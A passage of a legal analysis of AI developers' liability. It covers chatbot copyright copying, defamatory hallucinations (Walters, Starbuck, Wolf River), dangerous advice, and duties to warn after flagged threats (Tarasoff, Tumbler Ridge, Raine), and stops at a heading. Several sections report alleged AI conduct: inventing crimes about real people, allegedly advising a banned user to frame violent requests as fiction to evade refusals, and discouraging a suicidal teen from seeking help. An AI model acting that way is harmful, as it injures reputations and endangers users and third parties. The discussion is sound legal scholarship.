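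The two courts considered different evidence as well as different statutes. GEMA could show the model reproducing song after song nearly in full, whereas Getty was no longer pursuing a claim about outputs. The measurements for Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim* suggest that there may be no general answer to whether a model "contains" its training data. A court could reasonably find that a model's weights contain a copy of a famous chorus but no trace of an obscure one.

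OpenAI also argued that its users were responsible for the answers because they wrote the prompts. The Munich court disagreed, reasoning that OpenAI had chosen the training data and built and trained the model, and that such simple prompts did not make users responsible for the copying. The court ordered OpenAI to stop and held it liable for damages, finding it at least negligent. OpenAI appealed.

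If the judgment stands, a log that nobody read may matter more in Germany than in the United States, because a German court applying a negligence standard can ask why the company's filter let the answer through.

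## Defamation: false statements that no person believed or checked

No filter checked the chatbot's claim that the roof builder has a fraud conviction, so he has no log to ask about. He would sue for defamation, which requires a false statement about him that harms his reputation and reaches at least one other person. In the United States he must also prove that the publisher was at fault.

### Fault in American defamation law

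The fault requirement dates from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed a full-page advertisement, placed by supporters of Martin Luther King, that misstated how the police in Montgomery, Alabama, had treated protesters. The city commissioner in charge of the police sued, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a public official cannot recover damages without proving "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, the test does not depend on spite. The Court later extended it to public figures, such as celebrities and people who join a public controversy.

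The *Times* had news stories in its own files that contradicted the advertisement, but nobody had looked at them. The Court held that the files did not prove knowledge, because the required state of mind had to be "brought home" to the people responsible for publishing the advertisement, and that failing to check was negligence at most.

In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Court defined recklessness as publishing despite "serious doubts" about the truth. A publisher who merely fails to investigate is not reckless. But in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), a newspaper had neither interviewed the key witness nor listened to a tape that might have disproved its story. The Court treated purposeful avoidance of the truth as actual malice, which comes close to willful blindness.

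Private people have less to prove. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), each state has been free to set its own standard for them, as long as it requires some fault, and most chose negligence. If the statement concerned a public matter, a private claimant who proves only negligence can generally recover only for actual harm.

Under all these tests, courts look for a writer or editor who had the statement in mind. When a chatbot generates an accusation, the first person to read it is usually the user.

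### *Walters v. OpenAI*

On 3 May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl used ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl sat on the board of the foundation, a gun-rights group. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the exchange. Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new session and gave only a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links.

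Riehl entered the link again, and the output described a case about embezzlement by the foundation's unnamed treasurer. When he entered it once more, the output identified the treasurer as Mark Walters, a radio host whom Riehl had known for over a decade and who had never held the post. Riehl asked for the passage about Walters, and ChatGPT invented a paragraph. He searched for news of the accusation and found none, and the case number in the output belonged to an unrelated case. He then telephoned the head of the foundation, who told him it was all made up. Riehl published nothing. The next day he and Walters entered exactly the same prompts and could not reproduce the error.

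OpenAI had warned Riehl about errors when he signed up, in its terms of use and in a line below the text box. Walters sued without first telling OpenAI about the mistake. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him on three independent grounds.

Her first ground was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Given those warnings and his experience of ChatGPT's inventions, a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken it as fact, and Riehl did not believe it. Her second was that Walters had not proved negligence, let alone the actual malice that he had to prove as a public figure. Her third was that he could not recover damages. Walters had admitted that he suffered no harm, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* explains that Georgia law also barred punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction.

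The first ground depends heavily on Riehl, who had known Walters for ten years and held the document that disproved the accusation. Few readers of a false accusation are in that position. Even Riehl testified that he suspected for a time that the output might describe some other lawsuit, which is presumably why he went looking for one. A homeowner choosing a builder would have no such knowledge, and a general warning would not tell her which sentence to doubt. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters's lawyers called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who admits that a story may be untrue and tells it anyway. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, observes that there would be no point in bringing such claims if disclaimers defeated all of them.

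### Is a known error rate a fault?

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would invent things. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer said that a prudent person would not release a system that "makes up random false statements about others". Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise a developer would be liable for every error "no matter the care it took", which would be strict liability.

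Cason was right about the argument that Walters made, since no amount of care could satisfy a rule against releasing a fallible system. But a known error rate is still relevant to negligence. A carmaker knows that a few of its brakes will fail. It isn't liable in negligence for every failure, but it can be liable even if no engineer was thinking of the particular car that crashed. In Learned Hand's formula, the error rate counts towards the probability of harm, but the claimant still has to identify a precaution that would have been worth its cost.

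Walters identified no precaution that OpenAI should have taken. OpenAI's expert testified, without rebuttal, that checking the accuracy of every answer as the model generates it was not technically feasible. A narrower precaution might have been feasible. Few answers accuse a named person of a crime, and in those cases a program could look for a source and leave the accusation out if it finds none. Even in May 2023, when Riehl's version had no internet access, the system correctly declined to summarise the link, then invented a summary a moment later. A claimant with his own expert could have asked why OpenAI had not made the system more likely to keep refusing.

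Cason also measured OpenAI against the skill that members of its profession normally exercise, and the expert had called its efforts industry-leading. Eric Goldman's blog points out that a dominant company largely sets that standard for itself. Ordinary negligence law is more demanding. The owners of the two tugs without radios were held liable even though most of their industry didn't supply radios either.

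Her ruling on actual malice is harder to fault. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) quotes her requirement that OpenAI be aware of the probable falsity of "the specific challenged output itself". A model's low error rate gives nobody reason to think that a particular answer is probably false. The article also argues that the result encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors. It probably encourages warnings more, because they cost much less than reducing errors.

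### After a complaint

A complaint can give a company reason to expect a particular false statement before its chatbot makes it again. If a builder with no convictions complains that a chatbot says he has one, every later answer that repeats the claim will be false, even though most of the chatbot's statements may be true. An employee who has read the complaint, checked the court records and left the system unchanged therefore has good reason to believe that the next such answer will be false, without having seen it. This is the best argument that a company can have actual malice about an output nobody had in mind.

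Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has taken that argument furthest. Before suing Google, he sued Meta over its chatbot's false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol, and they settled. In December 2023 he complained publicly to Google about Bard, the predecessor of its Gemini chatbot. A Google employee wrote to him the same day, but two months later she told him she had been unable to help and had resigned. His lawyers' letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His suit lists 22 false outputs, all dated after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October. They include accusations of sexual assault and a shooting, and a claim that he was convicted of violating a restraining order.

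On 24 July, Delaware judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google relied on *Walters*, but she noted that Cason had decided that case after both sides had gathered evidence, and that Walters had given OpenAI no notice. Delaware also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. She would not consider Google's disclaimers yet, because nothing before her showed which users had seen them.

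Delaware requires only that a claim be possible at this stage, so the judge accepted some very weak allegations. Starbuck says Google's chatbot admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him and to having given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. A model that invents criminal records can also invent confessions and statistics, and nothing yet shows it had access to information about either the bias or the number of users. The letters are much better evidence, although their contents are not yet public. A letter about an invented assault would not obviously warn Google of an invented shooting, unless it said the system kept making up crimes.

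*Sullivan* also requires Starbuck to show that someone responsible for the output had the knowledge. This is stricter than agency law, which would impute to Google what its legal department learned. Google argues that letters to its lawyers do not show what its engineers knew. Adams replied that building such a system is a team effort, and that she could not yet rule out that the legal department was among those responsible for policing it. If courts accept Google's position, a company could protect itself by keeping complaints from reaching its engineers, although a claimant could then argue that the company purposefully avoided the truth.

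James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google for defamation over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the summaries included a claim in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He says the false claims continued into late September 2026, long after he had told Google about them. A federal judge in Chicago let part of his case proceed that month, and he filed an amended complaint on 14 October.

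Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has evidence of harm. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a suit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. In fact, no government had ever sued it. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the company had tried Google's correction tools without success before suing.

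Wolf River puts its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that it had asked too late, which left the case with the Minnesota courts (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Wolf River is not famous, but it may still have to prove actual malice. In *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star and Tribune* (1985), Minnesota's highest court required corporations to do so when they sue the media over matters of legitimate public interest. Google would first have to persuade the court that it counts as a media defendant.

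Companies can act on such complaints, at least crudely. In December 2024 *Ars Technica* reported that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to produce certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after the chatbot falsely described him as a convicted briber. Blocking a name also affects everyone else who shares it.

### Germany and England

German courts ask much less about fault when the claimant wants a statement stopped. In August 2025 the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted on the social network X that the campaign group Campact received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money and sought an urgent order.

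On 23 September 2025, Hamburg's regional court granted an order against xAI over Grok's claim that taxes fund Campact (LG Hamburg, 2025). Because the claim was damaging, xAI had to substantiate it, and it offered no support. The court held that AI authorship made no difference, since Grok had described its statements as based on facts and users would therefore give them particular weight. It also held that xAI had made the statements its own by presenting them on its account. The ruling did not require proof of what anyone at xAI knew. Each breach of the order could cost the company up to €250,000. When heise online tested Grok afterwards, Grok correctly answered that taxes do not fund Campact (*LG Hamburg*).

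The order covers one public post and awards no damages, which generally require at least negligence under German law. A Munich court went further on 28 May 2026, holding Google directly liable for false statements about two publishers in AI Overviews. Google argued that users know to check such answers. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that the court rejected this argument and noted that the sources cited in the summaries did not support the claims. Google said in June that it would appeal (Chee, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

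English law has long not required fault, even for damages. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had printed a comic sketch about an adulterous churchwarden called Artemus Jones, whom it believed to be imaginary. A real barrister of that name sued and won, although the jury had to assume that nobody at the paper meant him. The case is one of the closest precedents for a machine that attaches an invented crime to a real name. Claimants must now also show serious harm to reputation. Nataly Tedone, writing for Inforrm, thinks this would be difficult where, as in *Walters*, the only reader disbelieved the statement. She adds that English courts have not yet decided who counts as the publisher of a chatbot's answer.

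### Signals inside the model

A newspaper's files may contradict its story, and a language model may likewise contain signs that its answer is wrong. Researchers look for these signs by recording the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on the activations for true and false sentences. The classifier correctly labelled sentences as true or false 71 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

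Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, measured a model's uncertainty without examining its internals. They asked the model the same question several times and compared the meanings of the answers, because invented answers tend to vary. Riehl and Walters ran a rough version of this test when they repeated the prompts and did not get the accusation again.

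Two studies from 2025 bear more directly on what a developer could do now. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso and colleagues had a system with web search label the names, dates and citations in long answers as real or fabricated. They trained probes, which are simple formulas that turn a model's activations into a score, to predict those labels while the model was still writing. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the best detectors ranked a random fabricated item above a random real one 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Semantic entropy, which takes more computation because the model must answer repeatedly, did so 71% of the time.

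In *Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, Gekhman and colleagues tested how reliably three open-weight models could rank correct answers to factual questions above wrong ones. A probe that read the models' activations ranked the answers better than the models' outward signals did, by a relative margin of 40 per cent on average. For some questions, the probe ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, yet the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

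These results weaken the objection that any check would make a chatbot too slow, because a probe adds little computation. They do not show that probes can reliably detect defamation. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on fabricated items, but the builder is a real person, and the false part of the answer is his connection to a crime. Such a probe may miss that, although theirs also detected some errors in mathematical reasoning. Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that detectors trained on one kind of task often fail on another.

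Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose that 5 per cent of a chatbot's statements about named people are false, and that a detector catches 70 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the true ones, which is roughly what a score of 0.90 allows. Out of 1,000 statements, it would flag 35 false ones and 95 true ones. A flag would give an employee reason to check a statement, but not to think it probably false.

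#### Ignoring the signal

A developer that could read such a signal and does not is probably not reckless. The Court did not treat the *Times* as knowing what was in its own files, and a developer's staff know even less about activations that nobody has turned into a score. That changes if the developer's tests show that nine in ten accusations above a certain score are false, and its managers decide to let them through. The managers are then publishing a definable group of statements that they believe are probably false. Switching the detector off to avoid such results would resemble the conduct in *Harte-Hanks*.

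Negligence is a closer question, and the answer has changed since 2023, when Riehl typed his prompts and the research had barely begun. By late 2026 a developer can run a probe with little computation and respond to a high score with a web search, so a false alarm delays the user by a few seconds. If an answer accuses a named person of a crime, a court could reasonably find the developer careless for using neither a probe nor any other check. For answers about film plots, the expected harm is too small to support that finding. The duty would fall mainly on the developer, because a deployer that rents access to someone else's model usually cannot see the activations a probe reads.

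### The builder before and after a complaint

Suppose that the chatbot repeats the fraud accusation to several customers, and the builder complains after the first.

| Stage | Negligence in the United States | Actual malice in the United States | Order to stop in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the complaint | Possible, if the builder can identify a reasonable precaution that the developer omitted | No, since nobody doubted the statement | Yes, without proof of fault |
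| The complaint sits unread and the accusation recurs | Strong, because a careful company reads its complaints | Doubtful, unless staff deliberately avoided reading it | Yes |
| A responsible employee has checked the complaint, could stop the accusation and does not | Strong | Likely | Yes, with a fine for breaching any earlier order |

The builder, a private person, can probably recover for lost contracts in the second row, while Starbuck, a public figure, would need the third. The customer may be liable too. If she repeats the accusation on a neighbourhood forum, she publishes it herself, and a court could find her negligent for relying on one answer without checking it.

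The builder can complain only if he finds out about the accusation. Wolf River learned of it because former customers explained why they had cancelled. More often, a homeowner who reads that a builder is a fraudster will just hire someone else, and the only record of her reason will be in her chat history and on the AI company's servers.

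## Dangerous advice and flagged threats: when knowledge creates a duty to act

The builder may never hear of the accusation against him, but the forager learns that the chatbot was wrong as soon as his friend falls ill. The friend could sue the company for negligence, and so could the forager if he ate the mushroom too. Either would first have to show that the company owed him a duty of care. Courts consider what a defendant knew or should have known mainly to decide whether the defendant was careless, and a careless defendant who owed no duty is not liable. In most American states, a passer-by who recognises a poisonous mushroom in a stranger's basket has no legal duty to warn the stranger.

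Someone whose own conduct puts others at risk generally owes them reasonable care, but someone who only learns of a danger usually has no duty to act. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer about whether a mushroom is safe to eat adds to the danger. A company that reads a user's threat against a stranger and tells no one seems at first only to have learned of a danger.

### The mushroom encyclopedia

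In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, Putnam, alleging that the book gave misleading information about the most deadly species. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit ended the case without a trial. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the book, and the court held that a publisher has no duty to check the facts in what it publishes.

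Judge Joseph Sneed relied heavily on free speech. He thought liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas, and he invoked the same First Amendment values in declining to impose a duty of care. The readers had suggested limiting liability to books that give instructions for dangerous activities, but Sneed doubted a court could distinguish a book on exercising properly from one on living a good life. They had also asked for a warning that the book was incomplete. He answered that a publisher cannot know what to warn about without first checking the contents, which the court had just said it need not do.

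Patricia Smith died in July 1977 while following a liquid protein diet from a book. Her husband sued the publisher and lost in the Pennsylvania Superior Court's *last chance diet* decision. Other courts had already protected the publishers of a nursing textbook and of a metalworking guide containing a recipe for a mixture that exploded.

### Negligent misrepresentation

The mushroom readers also sued for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information on which that person reasonably relies. Most such claims concern money, as when an investor relies on a careless audit, but Section 311 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers physical injury. It extends to third parties whom the speaker should expect the listener to endanger, so it could protect the forager's friend. The speaker does not have to know that the information is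 false, because carelessness can include failing to find out whether it is true.

A Canadian tribunal has applied the doctrine to a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Another page on the site said he could not. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages.

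The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts. The duty was also easy to find, because Moffatt was a customer asking an airline about its own fares. A developer whose chatbot answers questions about everything has no comparable body of facts at hand. But it has a contract with the user, and its terms of service usually say that answers may be wrong.

### How much of *Winter* applies to a chatbot

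Putnam published a book that other people wrote. A chatbot company trained the model that composed the answer, so it is closer to the author than to the publisher. *Winter* did not decide what the book's two authors owed their readers.

Checking is also a narrower task for a chatbot than for a publisher, which would have to verify every statement in a book for readers whose plans it cannot predict. A chatbot receives the forager's description of one mushroom and his question about eating it before it answers. It could search field guides and attach a warning to that answer alone, so Sneed's objection to warnings is much weaker here. His worry about drawing lines is weaker too, since developers already train classifiers to pick out requests about weapons or self-harm. A court would still have to decide which subjects are dangerous enough to create a duty.

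The free-speech reason applies best to chatbots. A developer that fears paying for mistakes may make its chatbot refuse to discuss wild mushrooms or medicines. Refusals can also hurt people, such as someone who cannot afford a doctor and would have received a correct answer. A duty of reasonable care creates less of this pressure than a guarantee of accuracy, because the developer pays only if it omitted a check that was worth its cost. The case for such a duty is good when the user has said he is about to act and an error could kill him, but poor for general discussion of fungi, which resembles the book in *Winter*. The court in *Winter* also said that a book's contents are not a product, but whether a chatbot is one is a separate question.

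Even *Winter* allowed that a publisher may take on the burden of checking. The court cited *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), in which a woman slipped while wearing shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of guarantee. The magazine said it examined the goods, so it owed a duty of care to buyers who trusted the seal. A developer that advertises its health answers as tested by doctors would invite the same argument.

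### *Tarasoff*: a threat told in confidence

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help him commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered that nobody try to commit him. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

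In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California allowed Tatiana Tarasoff's parents to proceed with their suit against the therapists of the man who had killed her. Ordinarily, nobody has a legal duty to control another person's conduct or warn those whom it endangers. The court applied an exception for defendants who have a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the victim, and held that treating a patient creates one. A therapist who determines, or should have determined under professional standards, that a patient "presents a serious danger of violence to another" must use reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim. Depending on the facts, that could mean warning the victim or calling the police.

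The parents' claim against the police failed. The officers had heard from Moore about the danger and had questioned Poddar themselves, but this knowledge did not give them a duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar.

Two objections to the therapists' duty apply equally to software that looks for threats. Psychiatric associations told the court that predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The majority replied that the lives warnings might save justified the risk of unnecessary ones, and that a therapist only had to show ordinary professional skill. The therapists also argued that patients would stop confiding in them. The court held that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins", but it accepted that confidentiality matters and said that therapists should not routinely reveal threats, few of which patients ever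 carry out.

Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had actually predicted that Poddar would kill. He objected to holding therapists liable for violence they "should have" predicted, because such predictions were so unreliable that he saw no professional standard for judging a therapist who had failed to make one.

### Outside the therapist's office

*Where the Public Peril Begins* (Buckner and Firestone, 2000) reports that many observers first thought *Tarasoff* was an aberration that other states would not follow. Most states later required or permitted therapists to give warnings, though many narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill some child in his neighbourhood, and he killed a boy within a day. California's highest court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened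 an identifiable victim. In 1985 the state's legislature provided that therapists could be liable for failing to warn only if a patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

California courts have been cautious about imposing duties in other relationships. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), pastors had counselled a young man who they knew had attempted suicide. After he killed himself, the court refused to impose a therapist's duties on them. In a 2018 case about a student stabbed by a classmate in a laboratory, the court did extend protection to university students, because universities control their classrooms and students depend on them.

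*Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) matters most for detection tools. The court held that foreseeability and other policy considerations can limit an existing duty but cannot create one. A claimant must first show a special relationship or conduct by the defendant that created the risk. Under that rule, however many flags a user's account has, the company is not obliged to call anyone unless it already has a duty.

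A chatbot company resembles a therapist in some ways. Users tell it things they tell nobody else, and it can review what they write and close their accounts. But it has not examined them, and it has no power over them once they log out. It also has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom nobody at the company has ever dealt with. Courts could reasonably find a special relationship with users who come to a service for emotional support before they find one with users who ask for recipes.

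### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

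Both sides agree that OpenAI's automated systems flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, that employees reviewed it, that the company closed it without telling the police, and that she opened a second account. The table sets out the main disputes as reported in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). No court has made findings on these disputes.

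| Dispute | What claimants allege | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| The decision not to call the police | Its investigators recommended a referral to the Canadian police, and the company rejected it twice | Reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral |
| The reason | Concern for the company's reputation and valuation | It denies this and says that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not involved |
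| The second account | ChatGPT advised her to present violent requests as fiction, and a final conversation on the day of the attack had the title "School Shooting Timing" | It did not know of the account until after the shooting |
| ChatGPT's answers | It produced violent stories and discussed firearms and mass-casualty planning | It refused more than 1,800 prompts and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times |

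The suits also allege that the decision rested with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. Another executive, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision (Claims Journal, 2026).

Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that victims and their families have brought 37 claims. British Columbia has also sued. The families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack.

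#### Failing to call the police

The first negligence theory is that OpenAI should have reported the account in June 2025. Its actual knowledge is easier to prove than in any other case about a detection tool. Reviewing flagged accounts was the reviewers' job, so agency law treats what they read as known to the company. It is much less certain that OpenAI had a duty to act on that knowledge. In its motion to dismiss, which became public in early December, OpenAI denies having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It adds that more than 10,000 of Van Rootselaar's messages did not mention the school or any of the claimants. This argument draws on *Thompson*, because on OpenAI's account she had identified no one, unlike Poddar, who had in effect identified one woman.

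OpenAI's threshold was also stricter than *Tarasoff*, which requires a serious danger but not an imminent one. Poddar killed Tarasoff about two months after speaking to his psychologist. Van Rootselaar attacked the school eight months after the flag, so reviewers who looked for imminence would probably have missed even a sincere plan. OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible.

The claimants must also prove that a call would probably have prevented the shooting. In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist called the police, but they let Poddar go.

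#### What ChatGPT contributed

The families also argue that ChatGPT itself made the attack more likely. If they can prove this, they may not need to prove a special relationship. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station sent teenagers racing after a travelling disc jockey for a prize, and two of them caused a fatal accident. California's highest court held the station liable to the victim's family because its own broadcasts had created the danger. The Ninth Circuit distinguished *Weirum* in the mushroom case because publishing a book does not start a race. A long private exchange that encouraged one person to plan an attack would be closer to the broadcasts.

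OpenAI responds to this theory mostly with factual arguments. It accuses the claimants of quoting selectively and says that, after a run of safe replies in the autumn of 2025, Van Rootselaar complained about the newer model, said she would use another company's AI, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 per cent. The 1,800 refusals count in OpenAI's favour, but they don't rule out a few answers that helped her.

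Aiding and abetting is harder to prove because it generally requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help. OpenAI's staff knew about the first account and cut it off. Any help in the following months came through a second account, which OpenAI says nobody there knew about. The families would have to connect what the reviewers learned in June with what the software did later. A negligence claim does not need that connection, since a jury could ask whether a careful company would have recognised a user it had just banned. OpenAI says it is now improving its detection of repeat offenders, but federal evidence rules generally bar claimants from using later improvements to prove earlier negligence.

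#### Where the suits stand

In September OpenAI asked the federal court in California to send the cases to British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the shooting involves the province's "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools". The list also suggests whom OpenAI might blame if the cases reach trial.

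Canadian courts would not necessarily be more lenient with OpenAI. They require taverns, which profit from selling alcohol, to take care that drunk customers do not injure others, but in *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006) the Supreme Court of Canada refused to put that duty on people who host private parties. A company that sells access to a chatbot looks more like the tavern. Altman published a letter in a local newspaper saying he was "deeply sorry that ...", but British Columbia's Apology Act keeps apologies out of evidence when a court decides fault.

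On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat records in the complaints secret, except for weapons guidance and references to living third parties. She has set a hearing on the motion to dismiss for 11 February 2027 and has not ruled on liability.

### Florida State and *Raine*

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. One victim's widow says in a federal suit that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports a second suit, by the survivor Reese Gourley, against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises OpenAI's defence to the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to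 give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court had not decided OpenAI's motion when she replied.

OpenAI may be able to show that no employee read the gunman's chats. To support the claim that it could not have known, it would also have to show that no careful company would have noticed them, which would take evidence about what the chats contained and what its classifiers could detect at the time.

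Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court that August. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that the company's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. It also alleges that ChatGPT continued the conversations and discouraged him from seeking help. In its response of 25 November 2025, summarised in Particle News' *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case*, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It cites more than 100 occasions on which the chatbot directed him to crisis help, his existing risk factors, and misuse of the service. It also invokes Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content.

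The parents do not need *Tarasoff*'s exception for strangers, because their son was the user and the answers came from OpenAI's own system. Their case also does not depend on an employee having read the scores, because OpenAI could have programmed the service to end a conversation or alert a parent when a score was high. The scores would matter less if the service had responded to each one with effective help, so the two sides will probably argue over what the crisis messages achieved.

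### Does looking for threats create the liability?

If OpenAI had run no classifier, it could have said about Tumbler Ridge what it says about Florida State. Company lawyers may infer that a business is safer if it never looks for threats. American Journalism Review's *How Being Careful Can Hurt You In Court* describes a precedent from defamation law, in which the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued *The New Yorker* over quotations that he said its writer had invented. Judge Alex Kozinski held that the magazine had no duty to check the quotations, but that its fact-checking had raised enough doubts for a jury to consider liability. Without fact-checking, those doubts would not have arisen. The jury later cleared *The New Yorker*, but the magazine still had to go through a trial.

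Masson had to prove actual malice, which depends on what a publisher really thought. Negligence law also covers what a defendant should have known, so the comparison holds only under some versions of the duty. The table applies three versions to a company that says nothing about a dangerous user.

| The company | No special relationship with users | Duty only if staff conclude that the user is dangerous (Mosk's view) | Duty if staff conclude it or should have (*Tarasoff* majority) |
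|---|---|---|---|
| Runs no detection tool | Not liable for silence | Not liable | Possibly liable, if a careful company would have run one |
| Runs a tool but nobody reads the flags | Not liable for silence | Not liable, unless staff deliberately avoided the truth | Probably careless |
| Staff read the flag, conclude that the user is dangerous and tell nobody | Not liable for silence | Liable, if a report was a reasonable step | Liable, if a report was a reasonable step |

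The lawyers' inference is correct in the middle column, where a company can incur the duty only if its staff look. Mosk wanted to spare therapists from being judged on predictions that nobody could make reliably. If his rule applied to a company that chooses how many reviewers to hire, the company would have an incentive to hire none. California's present statute for therapists is closer to his view than to the majority's, so a court that applied it to chatbots would create the same incentive.

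In the right-hand column, ignorance is a defence only if it was reasonable. A case against a company that never checked its chats would still be harder to prove, because there would be no flag to show a jury. But the chats are usually still on its servers, and a claimant's expert could run a standard classifier over them to show what the company would have found. A company that did check faces a greater risk of punitive damages, which California allows for conscious disregard of other people's safety. A jury may also be angrier with people who read a threat and did nothing.

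Some claimants will argue that a company assumes a duty merely by scanning. American law does require reasonable care from people who volunteer a protective service, typically if their carelessness increases the danger or if someone relied on them. A school that stopped monitoring its pupils' messages because a chatbot company had promised to send alerts would have a good claim if the company carelessly failed to send them. But members of the public who have never heard of the scanning have not relied on it. Closing Van Rootselaar's account also did not obviously increase the danger, since leaving it open would hardly have been safer. If scanning alone created a duty to everyone, the lawyers would be right to advise companies against scanning. Whether fear of liability changes what developers build is a separate question.

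### A duty to report

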